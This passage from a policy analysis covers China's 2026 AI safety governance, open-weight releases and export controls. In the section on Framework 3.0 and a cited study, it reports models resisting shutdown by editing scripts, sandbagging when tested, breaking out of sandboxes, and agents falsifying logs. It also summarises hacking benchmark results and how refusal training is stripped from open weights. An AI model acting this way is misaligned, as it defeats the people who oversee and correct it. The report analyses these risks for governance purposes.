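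Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a detailed official response in September. The Straits Times reports that he saw American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a serious danger to the computer systems behind China's essential services. His concern was what Americans might do to Chinese networks, rather than developers losing control of their own models.

Chen's essay appeared in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Lee counts six categories of AI risk in it and notes that Chen began with political security. Chen warned of hostile forces that use synthetic video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and of unrest after a convincing forgery of a senior leader. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring, and domestic technology, but did not suggest slowing AI development. A minister who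 thinks this way may well want a Chinese Mythos as soon as possible.

### Xi's speech and the regulator's statement

On 17 July Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in the event's nine-year history. He asked the authorities to pay close attention to both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control". The two terms are close to the categories in the Framework from the standards committee TC260, where intrinsic risks are flaws in the technology itself and derivative risks are its wider effects on society.

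*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked at the conference that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Xi's wording was indeed close to what a safety researcher might write. But in the reported remarks he did not give any agency a task or a deadline, and his other main theme was the benefit of spreading AI, including to poorer countries.

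The CAC followed with its own statement on loss of control and on risks from combining AI with biology, which AI Safety in China covered on 10 September. The mention of biology is the more surprising of the two, because CAICT had left weapons out of its long safety report ten months earlier and TC260's standards include no test for them. The CAC runs the filing procedure, so it is better placed than any other agency to demand such a test. Some prominent scientists had already raised their estimates of the danger. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said in a lecture published in March that the threat of CBRN misuse had gone from "low" to "medium".

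### Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" in its opening chapter, and in the same sentence makes preventing safety risks the starting point and ultimate aim of governance. An official deciding whether to delay a promising model would get little help from this. But TC260 does set a minimum: the authorities should act promptly against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development.

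#### From a possibility to reported incidents

In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. The 2026 text describes several warning signs as things that have already happened, according to reports from the industry:

- Some models that received an order to shut down kept working, and changed or disabled the shutdown script.
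- Some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models that wanted a better test score exploited flaws in their isolated environment and broke into real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control, interrupt and test. The effect on testing is the most awkward for regulators, because good results prove less if a model can tell when it is being tested. This applies to the results Chinese companies submit for filing.

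TC260 names no companies in this passage. The break-ins match those that American developers disclosed over the summer, but Chinese models have shown similar behaviour. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British testing environment in August. In October, a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, tested ten frontier models on tasks that an agent could complete only through malicious action. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, according to AI Safety in China. Agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Better reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour, and mainly replaced deception with open rule-breaking that the agent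 justified to itself. China Mobile is also the lead drafter of the planned mandatory standard for agents, so the drafters have good reason to know that logs offer little protection if an agent can edit them.

#### Self-improvement and catastrophic risk

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows this self-accelerating tendency. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

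Vigilance is a mild response to such a large danger. Still, loss of control had moved from being a subject for Gao Wen and a few other scientists in 2021 to the preface of a document written under the internet regulator's guidance by 2026.

TC260 also calls for active study of shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It doesn't say who should share them, but it probably means other countries too, since the same passage mentions coordinating domestic and international governance. Any norms that come out of the study would still have to be adopted, and no company has to wait for the result before releasing a model.

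The principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" was already in version 2.0. In version 3.0, TC260 singles out loss of control over agents as a prominent risk. It also wants China to build a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Apart from the laws, this is almost word for word what the Politburo asked for in April 2025, seventeen months before version 3.0.

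#### Agents and the sandbox

The chapter on risks sorts the dangers of agents into four groups:

- An agent has too many permissions, or someone steals its identity.
- It misunderstands its task or takes on an attacker's goal.
- Someone tampers with the tools it uses.
- Its memory becomes corrupted, or someone steals it.

TC260 also gives agents a nine-page appendix on risk management, longer than the other two appendices combined. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the emphasis. He said that agents' actions in the virtual world now have tangible effects in the real one.

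TC260 connects agents to loss of control more directly in a passage on cyberattacks. It describes an agent that is given a legitimate task but oversteps the rules, forms the intention to attack a computer system and carries out the attack. In serious cases, this could cause a large incident without warning. Because the task itself is legitimate, filtering out malicious requests would not prevent such an attack.

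TC260's approach to new products includes a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try something under official supervision with room for mistakes. Engineers also use "sandbox" for the isolated environments that some models have escaped. TC260 wants its sandbox to be "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" and presents it mainly as a way to help innovation. It could also give officials an early look at a risky agent before it is widely used. That depends on who has to take part, because developers who don't want to be watched will stay out of a voluntary sandbox.

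#### Grading one system

Framework 3.0 keeps version 2.0's three criteria for matching precautions to risk: the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

Suppose an electricity company builds an agent that finds faults in the grid and reroutes power without waiting for an operator. On version 2.0's five-level scale, in SESEC's translation, the company might grade it like this:

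| Criterion | Trial at one substation | Use across a province |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure |
| Intelligence | Plans and carries out several steps alone | Plans and carries out several steps alone |
| Scale | 3,000 households | 20 million households |
| Possible level | Considerable (third of five) | Extremely serious (the highest) |

These levels are illustrative, and a regulator could weigh the criteria differently. But the software is the same in both columns, so the company would have to add protections as it expands. For example, the company might require an operator's approval before the agent cuts power to any line that serves a hospital.

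The criteria work much less well for a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, to write the code for its successor. Such a model may be extremely intelligent, but its setting (an office) and its scale (a few hundred engineers) could both lower its grade. Yet this is the system most likely to produce the self-acceleration that worries TC260, and loss of control depends more on what a system can do than on how many people use it.

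### What binds a developer today

Wen says that Framework 3.0 isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies. The other documents of 2026 range from binding rules to speeches:

| Document | Force | What it adds on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures, April | Binding | Review of AI projects before they begin |
| Rules on human-like companions, in force July | Binding | Nothing specific |
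| Joint guidelines on agents, May | Official guidance | Controls to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, September | Guides judges who apply existing law | Makes a developer's precautions relevant to its liability |
| Framework 3.0, September | Voluntary | Detailed description of the risk, and advice |
| Speeches and articles by leaders and officials | None for companies | Signs of what later rules may contain |

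The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the final text of the binding ethics measures on 2 April. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before work starts, and certain high-risk projects need an extra round of expert review. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version has no such exception. An institution may hire an outside centre to do the review, but the same centre can't do both rounds for one project.

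Unlike filing, this duty could cover a model that its developer never offers to the public. Its value depends on what the committees look for. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute still had to write the supporting standards on risk assessment and reviewers' skills. A company's own committee also seems unlikely to stop the company's most important project.

The court's opinion of 7 September takes effect at the other end, after someone has suffered harm. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that its 24 provisions create no new law but carry significant practical authority in the courts. They make ordinary fault liability the general rule for harm involving AI, so an injured person normally has to prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault. The court chose this rule to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young.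 In judging fault, courts should consider:

- how autonomous and transparent the system was
- how much risk it carried
- what the parties did to prevent harm
- how well they could foresee and control the risk

According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary adds that the more autonomous an AI system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers have relative to its users.

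If a company tells an agent to free up space on a server and the agent deletes a customer's database, the customer has to prove more than the deletion to win a claim against the developer. She might win by showing that the developer knew the agent ignored its limits and sold it without a confirmation step. After September 2026 the developer would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour, because TC260 has published a description of it. That text is voluntary, but it could gain some legal weight this way.

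Liability is a poor defence against catastrophe, however. No developer could pay for a national disaster, and victims of a smaller disaster rarely have the test records that would prove fault. Zhao reports that judges in copyright cases may require a developer to produce its training records. A similar power to require safety test records would be more useful here.

### A law without an official draft

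A national AI law would be an obvious place to require testing for loss of control. On 31 July the NDRC said it would speed up work on one, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. On 3 November the NDRC again promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Nobody has published an official draft, so outsiders can't easily check whether work is speeding up.

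The November statement included a more specific plan for safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). Standards that apply from development onward could cover models that filing misses. But AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, found no timetable or text for them.

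Wang also argued for international cooperation at the briefing. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) quotes him as saying that there had been several AI safety incidents around the world that year, and that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international one. He probably meant Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July after more restricted American models proved less useful. He proposed joint work on safety standards, reports of software flaws, risk warnings and emergency response. His remarks also promoted Chinese models, but the measures he proposed are sensible.

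Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have meanwhile written proposals of their own:

- *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.* Its "Model Law" includes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, according to Legal 500. In an outline of version 4.0 this spring, the group added "extreme safety risks". Developers of foundation models, the general models on which others build, would have to monitor and assess such risks and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The same duties would apply to agents.
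- *China University of Political Science and Law.* This group published a full draft in 2024. In a new article on research priorities, it wrote that AI's risks were shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It wants safety standards for frontier technology, emergency procedures and clear accountability for extreme risks.
- *Nanjing University.* Its draft of 9 April has 13 pages, against about 30 for each of the others, and leaves the details to later regulations. It would ban uses such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors.

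The Nanjing draft shows how a general law could pass without doing much about loss of control. Its high-risk category covers uses in courts, schools, hospitals and critical infrastructure, as well as systems that may cause systemic risk through their capacity for "social mobilization" (a term also used in the filing rules), automated decisions or spread across borders. A regulator could stretch this category to include a model that copies itself to foreign servers, but the category includes no clear duty to test for that.

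Two articles in state media in April opposed a unified law altogether. They argued that "conditions are not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The argument has some merit, since the CAC and its partners wrote the companion rules quickly without such a law. But those agencies have mostly written rules for products that the public already uses, and a rule on loss of control needs to be in place before the product exists.

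### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

A sceptic has several reasons to read China's new language as diplomacy. Xi spoke at an international conference. TC260 released Framework 3.0 with a full English translation ten days before Xi met Donald Trump in Washington, and used it to promote a China-led international organisation. In November Xi again called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

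The timing of the Framework proves little, because TC260 had released the two earlier versions in September too. Much of the year's material was also plainly meant for Chinese readers rather than Americans, including the Ministry of State Security's guide to lobster farming and Chen's essay, which he published in a specialist Chinese journal.

The essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, is stronger evidence. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read Qiushi to learn which ideas are acceptable, so the essay makes it easier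 for them to raise the subject. But the essay is about global governance, so it may also serve foreign policy.

The better sceptical argument is that the officials mean what they say but care more about other things. Lee thinks the main Chinese debate is about how to spread AI quickly without weakening the Party's control over information and social order. The people who work on frontier risk have far less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. When Amodei proposed a slower pace in September, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

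Contacts close to the regulators also told Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai in July that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They heard that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. Graylin and colleagues therefore expect proposals about loss of control to get little support in Beijing, and see better prospects for joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

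Their findings may already be somewhat out of date, because they visited before the CAC's statement, Framework 3.0, the Qiushi essay and ByteDance's new safety department. Laboratories may also do more than they publish. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks internally without releasing the results. Powerful agencies have also begun to act on loss of control, above all the CAC, which issued the guidelines on agents and proposed a mandatory standard with an emergency stop.

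By the end of 2026, no one could credibly claim that the Chinese state ignored loss of control. It was still fair to say that the state asked little of developers, since none of the year's binding rules specifically requires a company to check whether its model resists shutdown or deceives its testers. Unlike Amodei, Beijing has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, though Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments.

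Lee also questions whose control Xi means by "human control". The answer matters less for preventing accidents, because an off switch that works for the Party also stops a runaway agent. It matters a great deal to anyone who fears what the Party would do with an extremely capable system that obeys it perfectly.

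## Open-weight releases and proposed export controls, 2026

A company can shut down an AI system only while it controls the copy that is running. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, neither it nor the Chinese government controls the copies other people download. Open weights are therefore the strongest basis for the claim that Chinese developers are reckless. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls. The details suggest that open release would continue, although some people took the proposal to mean it would end.

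### What a developer gives up

A company that runs its model as an online service guards against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding filters, monitoring what customers ask and closing suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them. Developers usually add refusal training late, after the model has learned most of what it knows. A user can undo this training with a fairly small set of examples in which the model answers harmful requests, without erasing the model's knowledge.

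The developer also can't see how people use downloaded copies of the model. If criminals use one to plan an attack on a hospital's network, the company can't warn the hospital or block the next attempt.

Being able to recall a model matters because its capabilities can grow after release. Testers measure what it can do with the tools available at the time, but people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights, such as connecting them to better software or training them on specialised data. Because open weights cannot be recalled, a developer needs a wider margin of safety before an open release than before a closed one.

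Chinese experts are aware of this problem. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised it in May at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, said DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous through an open model and then earn money from a hosted version of it. Li also cited trust, saying that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API".

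The shortage of computing power also encourages Chinese developers to release their models' weights. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. A company that can't serve the whole world from its own data centres can release the weights so that customers can run the model in theirs, and outside developers improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to a model once they have its weights.

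ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted income from the API.

The government has its own reasons for supporting openness. Ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. Developing countries that build on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese standards, which the law professor Zhang Huibin calls "using technology to carry rules". Xi encouraged open source in his July speech but also called for security and controllability, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

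Open weights also benefit foreigners. A hospital can use an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and a start-up can adapt one cheaply. Outside researchers can test it without the developer's permission, and much of the evidence of weaknesses in Chinese safeguards came from such tests. Open models also help cyber defenders. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers share their training data and code, so outsiders can examine how a model behaves more easily than what it learned from.

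A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a further defence, that publishing the largest models changes little because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States already has better ones. Few people can run such a model at home, since 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, but a criminal group can rent suitable machines for a few days. The engineer's argument also addresses only threats to China, and most people worried about open weights are thinking of threats to everyone.

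### Kimi K3

Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Anzen Research, a little-known group that audits models. It ranked first on a leaderboard for building websites, based on blind comparisons by developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable open-weight model.

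The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3 between the two dates and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They ran two hacking tests. One, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each built on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model starts by reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, then tries to read and change the program's memory, and finally tries to run code of its choice, which gives an attacker control.

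The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to find its own way through.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model could run its own code | No figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
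| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | No figure | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 performed clearly better than the best earlier open model but clearly worse than the leading American ones. It completed the attack in one of ten tries, so its true success rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. If that rate is 10 percent, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, and nobody can close the account of someone who runs the model on rented machines. But the simulated network had no defenders, K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself when told to and given initial access.

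K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The American closed models were again tested without the filters on their public versions, so an ordinary attacker would get less help from them than the table shows, but would get all of K3's measured ability.

#### How long defenders have

The risk from an open release depends partly on how far the model trails the closed frontier. A closed model can help software makers find and fix flaws before criminals have anything as good, which was the purpose of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. UK AISI and CAISI estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is too uncertain to give a reliable lag in months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier, which gives a rough idea of the usual lag.

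UK AISI's first study of how far the leading open models trail closed ones at hacking found that the gap had shrunk in 2026, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. The study included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these models' developers, but the British government made the measurements.

A delay of a few months gives companies time to patch software, but it helps much less against biological weapons because nobody can develop and distribute a precautionary vaccine in four months. The joint evaluation covered only hacking, and Moonshot is not known to have published tests of K3's biological capabilities. This gap is a more serious criticism of the release than the hacking risk. On the published evidence, K3 added a moderate amount to the hacking capabilities already available for download, but when the release became irreversible, the public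 had no good evidence either way about whether K3 could help someone make biological weapons.

An audit done after an open-weight release can't undo it, though it can inform the next one. Anzen Research found that K3 nearly always recognised when it was being tested, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour changed several-fold between two set-ups. Some of the refusals Anzen recorded came from the hosting company's filters rather than from the model, and those filters aren't included when the model is downloaded.

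#### Release in stages

Moonshot released the model's weights 11 days after launching the service, which was a small precaution whatever the company intended. Such a delay gives outsiders time to test a model while its developer can still withdraw it. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, and its weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The value of a delay depends on whether the developer would withhold the weights after a bad result. Moonshot had announced its release date in advance, and four days was very little time to act on the institutes' findings.

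TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot published K3 under a custom licence. Criminals will ignore a licence, though it can restrain a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect.

### The draft of 16 October

In the summer the commerce ministry had already consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign downloads of their weights while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

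On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. Of the 40, the ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

These are the main AI entries, drawn mostly from Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026):

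| Subject | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that pass any one of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set performance levels, such as a choice among 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy |
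| Hacking | Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Using AI to help find software flaws |
| Chips and computing clusters | None | Design of advanced AI chips; fast links between chips in large clusters |

A model needs a licence if it meets any of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
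- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model can exceed the parameter limit while staying below the limit on training compute. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. If a model of K3's size used 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about a quarter of the compute limit. It would still need a licence because it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

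Rong applied the thresholds to other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it falls below the second threshold but meets the third. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the search company Baidu, has more than 2 trillion parameters. The third threshold, a top-ten ranking, is the most flexible because a model can drop out within months, but companies would need to know whose ranking counts.

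All three conditions measure how large or advanced a model is rather than how dangerous it is. A small model trained specifically on virology could be much more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements, yet it might not need a licence.

### What the draft would mean for Kimi

K3 exceeds the limit on parameters, but the ministries exempt technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Its published weights are therefore outside the controls. A successor would be treated differently. If Moonshot trained a new model with 3 trillion parameters, using no core or important data, the rules would depend on how the model left China:

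| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Not controlled |
| Publishes the weights | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Runs the unpublished model on its own cloud abroad | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installs the unpublished model in a foreign bank's data centre | Controlled, and generally needs an ordinary licence |
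| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Controlled, and generally needs an ordinary licence |

The commerce ministry said in a Q&A accompanying Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) that automatic licensing would let companies export almost as soon as they reported. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reported that future open releases could get automatic licences.

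The hacking entries are less clear. K3 can try to build attacks on software, so officials could in theory treat a similar model as technology for generating malicious code and ban its export. They more likely mean specialised tools, since a broad reading would cover nearly every capable coding model and contradict the ministry's stated support for open source.

#### The duty to register

One part of the proposal took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control. When registering, they name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Each company decides whether its technology is on the list. The registration form suits a sale much better than a public download, because nobody can list everyone who will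 download the technology.

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in the commentary *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had nevertheless registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported that the account told companies to carry on business as usual. The account had a strong reason to reassure foreign customers, but the companies could easily have contradicted a false claim about their own releases.

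Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. No final catalogue was publicly known by early December, so presumably the duty to register still applied and the new licence requirements did not.

### Safety or advantage

The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for controlling AI exports. It said criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that it wanted AI to remain under human control. The proposed ban on such code fits this explanation, as does a ban in the biomedicine section on exporting ways to modify dangerous microbes, described in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

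Other entries fit it poorly. The same draft bans the export of technology for making perovskite solar panels, a promising new type in which Chinese companies lead. The ministry says solar technology has uses in defence and space, but protecting an industrial lead is the simpler explanation. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

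A recent case of the kind Cui had in mind involved the Chinese start-up behind the agent Manus, which moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus ended it in August. Rong thinks the affair did much to bring about the new controls. In OODA Loop's account of the summer meetings, regulators asked companies how to keep the West from acquiring technology and promising start-ups, which supports Rong's view.

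The proposed treatment of open release is the clearest sign of the ministries' priorities. They propose an automatic licence for publishing a model's weights, but generally a stricter, ordinary licence for installing a model for one known customer, such as a bank. A government worried mainly about catastrophic misuse would be strictest about publication, which gives the model to everyone permanently, and could be more relaxed about the bank. The ministries' approach makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable secrets from rivals while spreading Chinese models as widely as possible.

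Safety is therefore part of the motive for the draft, but strategic advantage explains more of it. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, also found both motives. It said that Chinese officials were worried by the hacking ability of models such as Mythos, and that Chinese companies were trying to build their own.

Yuyuan Tantian argues for open weights on safety grounds. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let universities and governments check for dangers that only the developer could otherwise find. This is a good argument about research but a weaker one about protection, because the people who find a dangerous flaw in published weights can't repair the copies others already have.

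#### Whether open release will continue

The draft would not end open release, and the companies seem to have influenced it. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Limits on foreign downloads were under discussion in the summer, but by October the proposal was for an automatic licence.

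But the controls would give Beijing a way to stop a release that it doesn't have today. If large models were on the restricted list, the ministries could withdraw automatic licensing from a particular type of model and examine each case. Chinese scholars have proposed stricter systems:

- *Chen Bing* of Nankai University wants three tiers. Companies would file basic open-source technology with the authorities, frontier technology would need a security assessment and export controls, and core national security technology would generally stay closed.
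- *Huang Li* wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could help find flaws in computer systems.

Huang's rule on weapons addresses catastrophic risk better than anything in the October draft, because it depends on what a model can do. The rule on software flaws is probably far too broad, since programmers also need to find flaws to fix them. Read strictly, it would have prevented the release of K3's weights.

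American law did not restrict open-weight releases either. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. In August, Cheung and Wang found that the US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights.

### Copied models and risks to American users

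American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission, a charge that is easy to confuse with recklessness. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The charge is mainly about property and fair competition, since a copied model is no more dangerous than an equally capable one trained from scratch. Distillation becomes a safety problem if the copy has the original's abilities without its safeguards.

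The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than the best American models. This may be because American services refuse or filter many hacking requests, so a company that copies their answers collects few good examples. If so, stronger American safeguards also slow the spread of dangerous skills to Chinese models, even without an agreement.

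The second charge is that Chinese models endanger the businesses that use them. Cheung and Wang report that by July people in Washington were discussing both a ban on open-weight models from particular countries and labels that show where a model was made.

A downloaded model running on a company's own servers doesn't send data to China by itself. It could still write insecure code, follow an attacker's hidden instructions or behave badly in rare, untested situations, and a buyer can't easily rule this out without the training data. These are good reasons for a power company to be careful, but they concern harm to the user. A model could be safe for the power company and still give useful help to someone who wants to make a weapon.

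A ban based on country of origin would not cover American open models, even though nobody could recall their weights after release either. Chatham House opposes a ban on Chinese open models in Britain because it would do the most harm to companies that can't afford the leading American services. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

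## China in international AI safety talks, 2023 to 2026

China has taken part in international talks on AI safety since 2023 and has signed or proposed many statements, but none of them requires a Chinese company to test a model or hold one back. A government that fears another country's models has to reach an agreement before they are released, because neither an American ban nor a Chinese export licence can control copies that people have already downloaded.

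### From Bletchley to Geneva

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. He called for human control of AI, a system of tests graded by risk, and an equal right for all countries to develop AI. He also objected to "exclusive groups" that hold others back, clearly meaning the United States, which had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before. Chinese proposals have combined concern about safety with complaints about export controls ever since.

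In November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China attended the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The Paris statement said much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration, so whether a country signed it is weak evidence of how cautious or reckless that country is.

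The United States and China began talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in California the previous November. The Americans sent specialists in technology and national security, while a diplomat responsible for North America led a Chinese delegation drawn from several ministries. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

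The talks probably stalled mainly because the two sides wanted to discuss different problems. Washington wanted to talk about technical risk and would not negotiate over chip controls, which Beijing considered a large part of the subject. The choice of delegates made this worse, since diplomats who handle US-China relations as a whole can say little about how to test a model. As the American election approached, neither government had much reason to make promises that the next president might drop.

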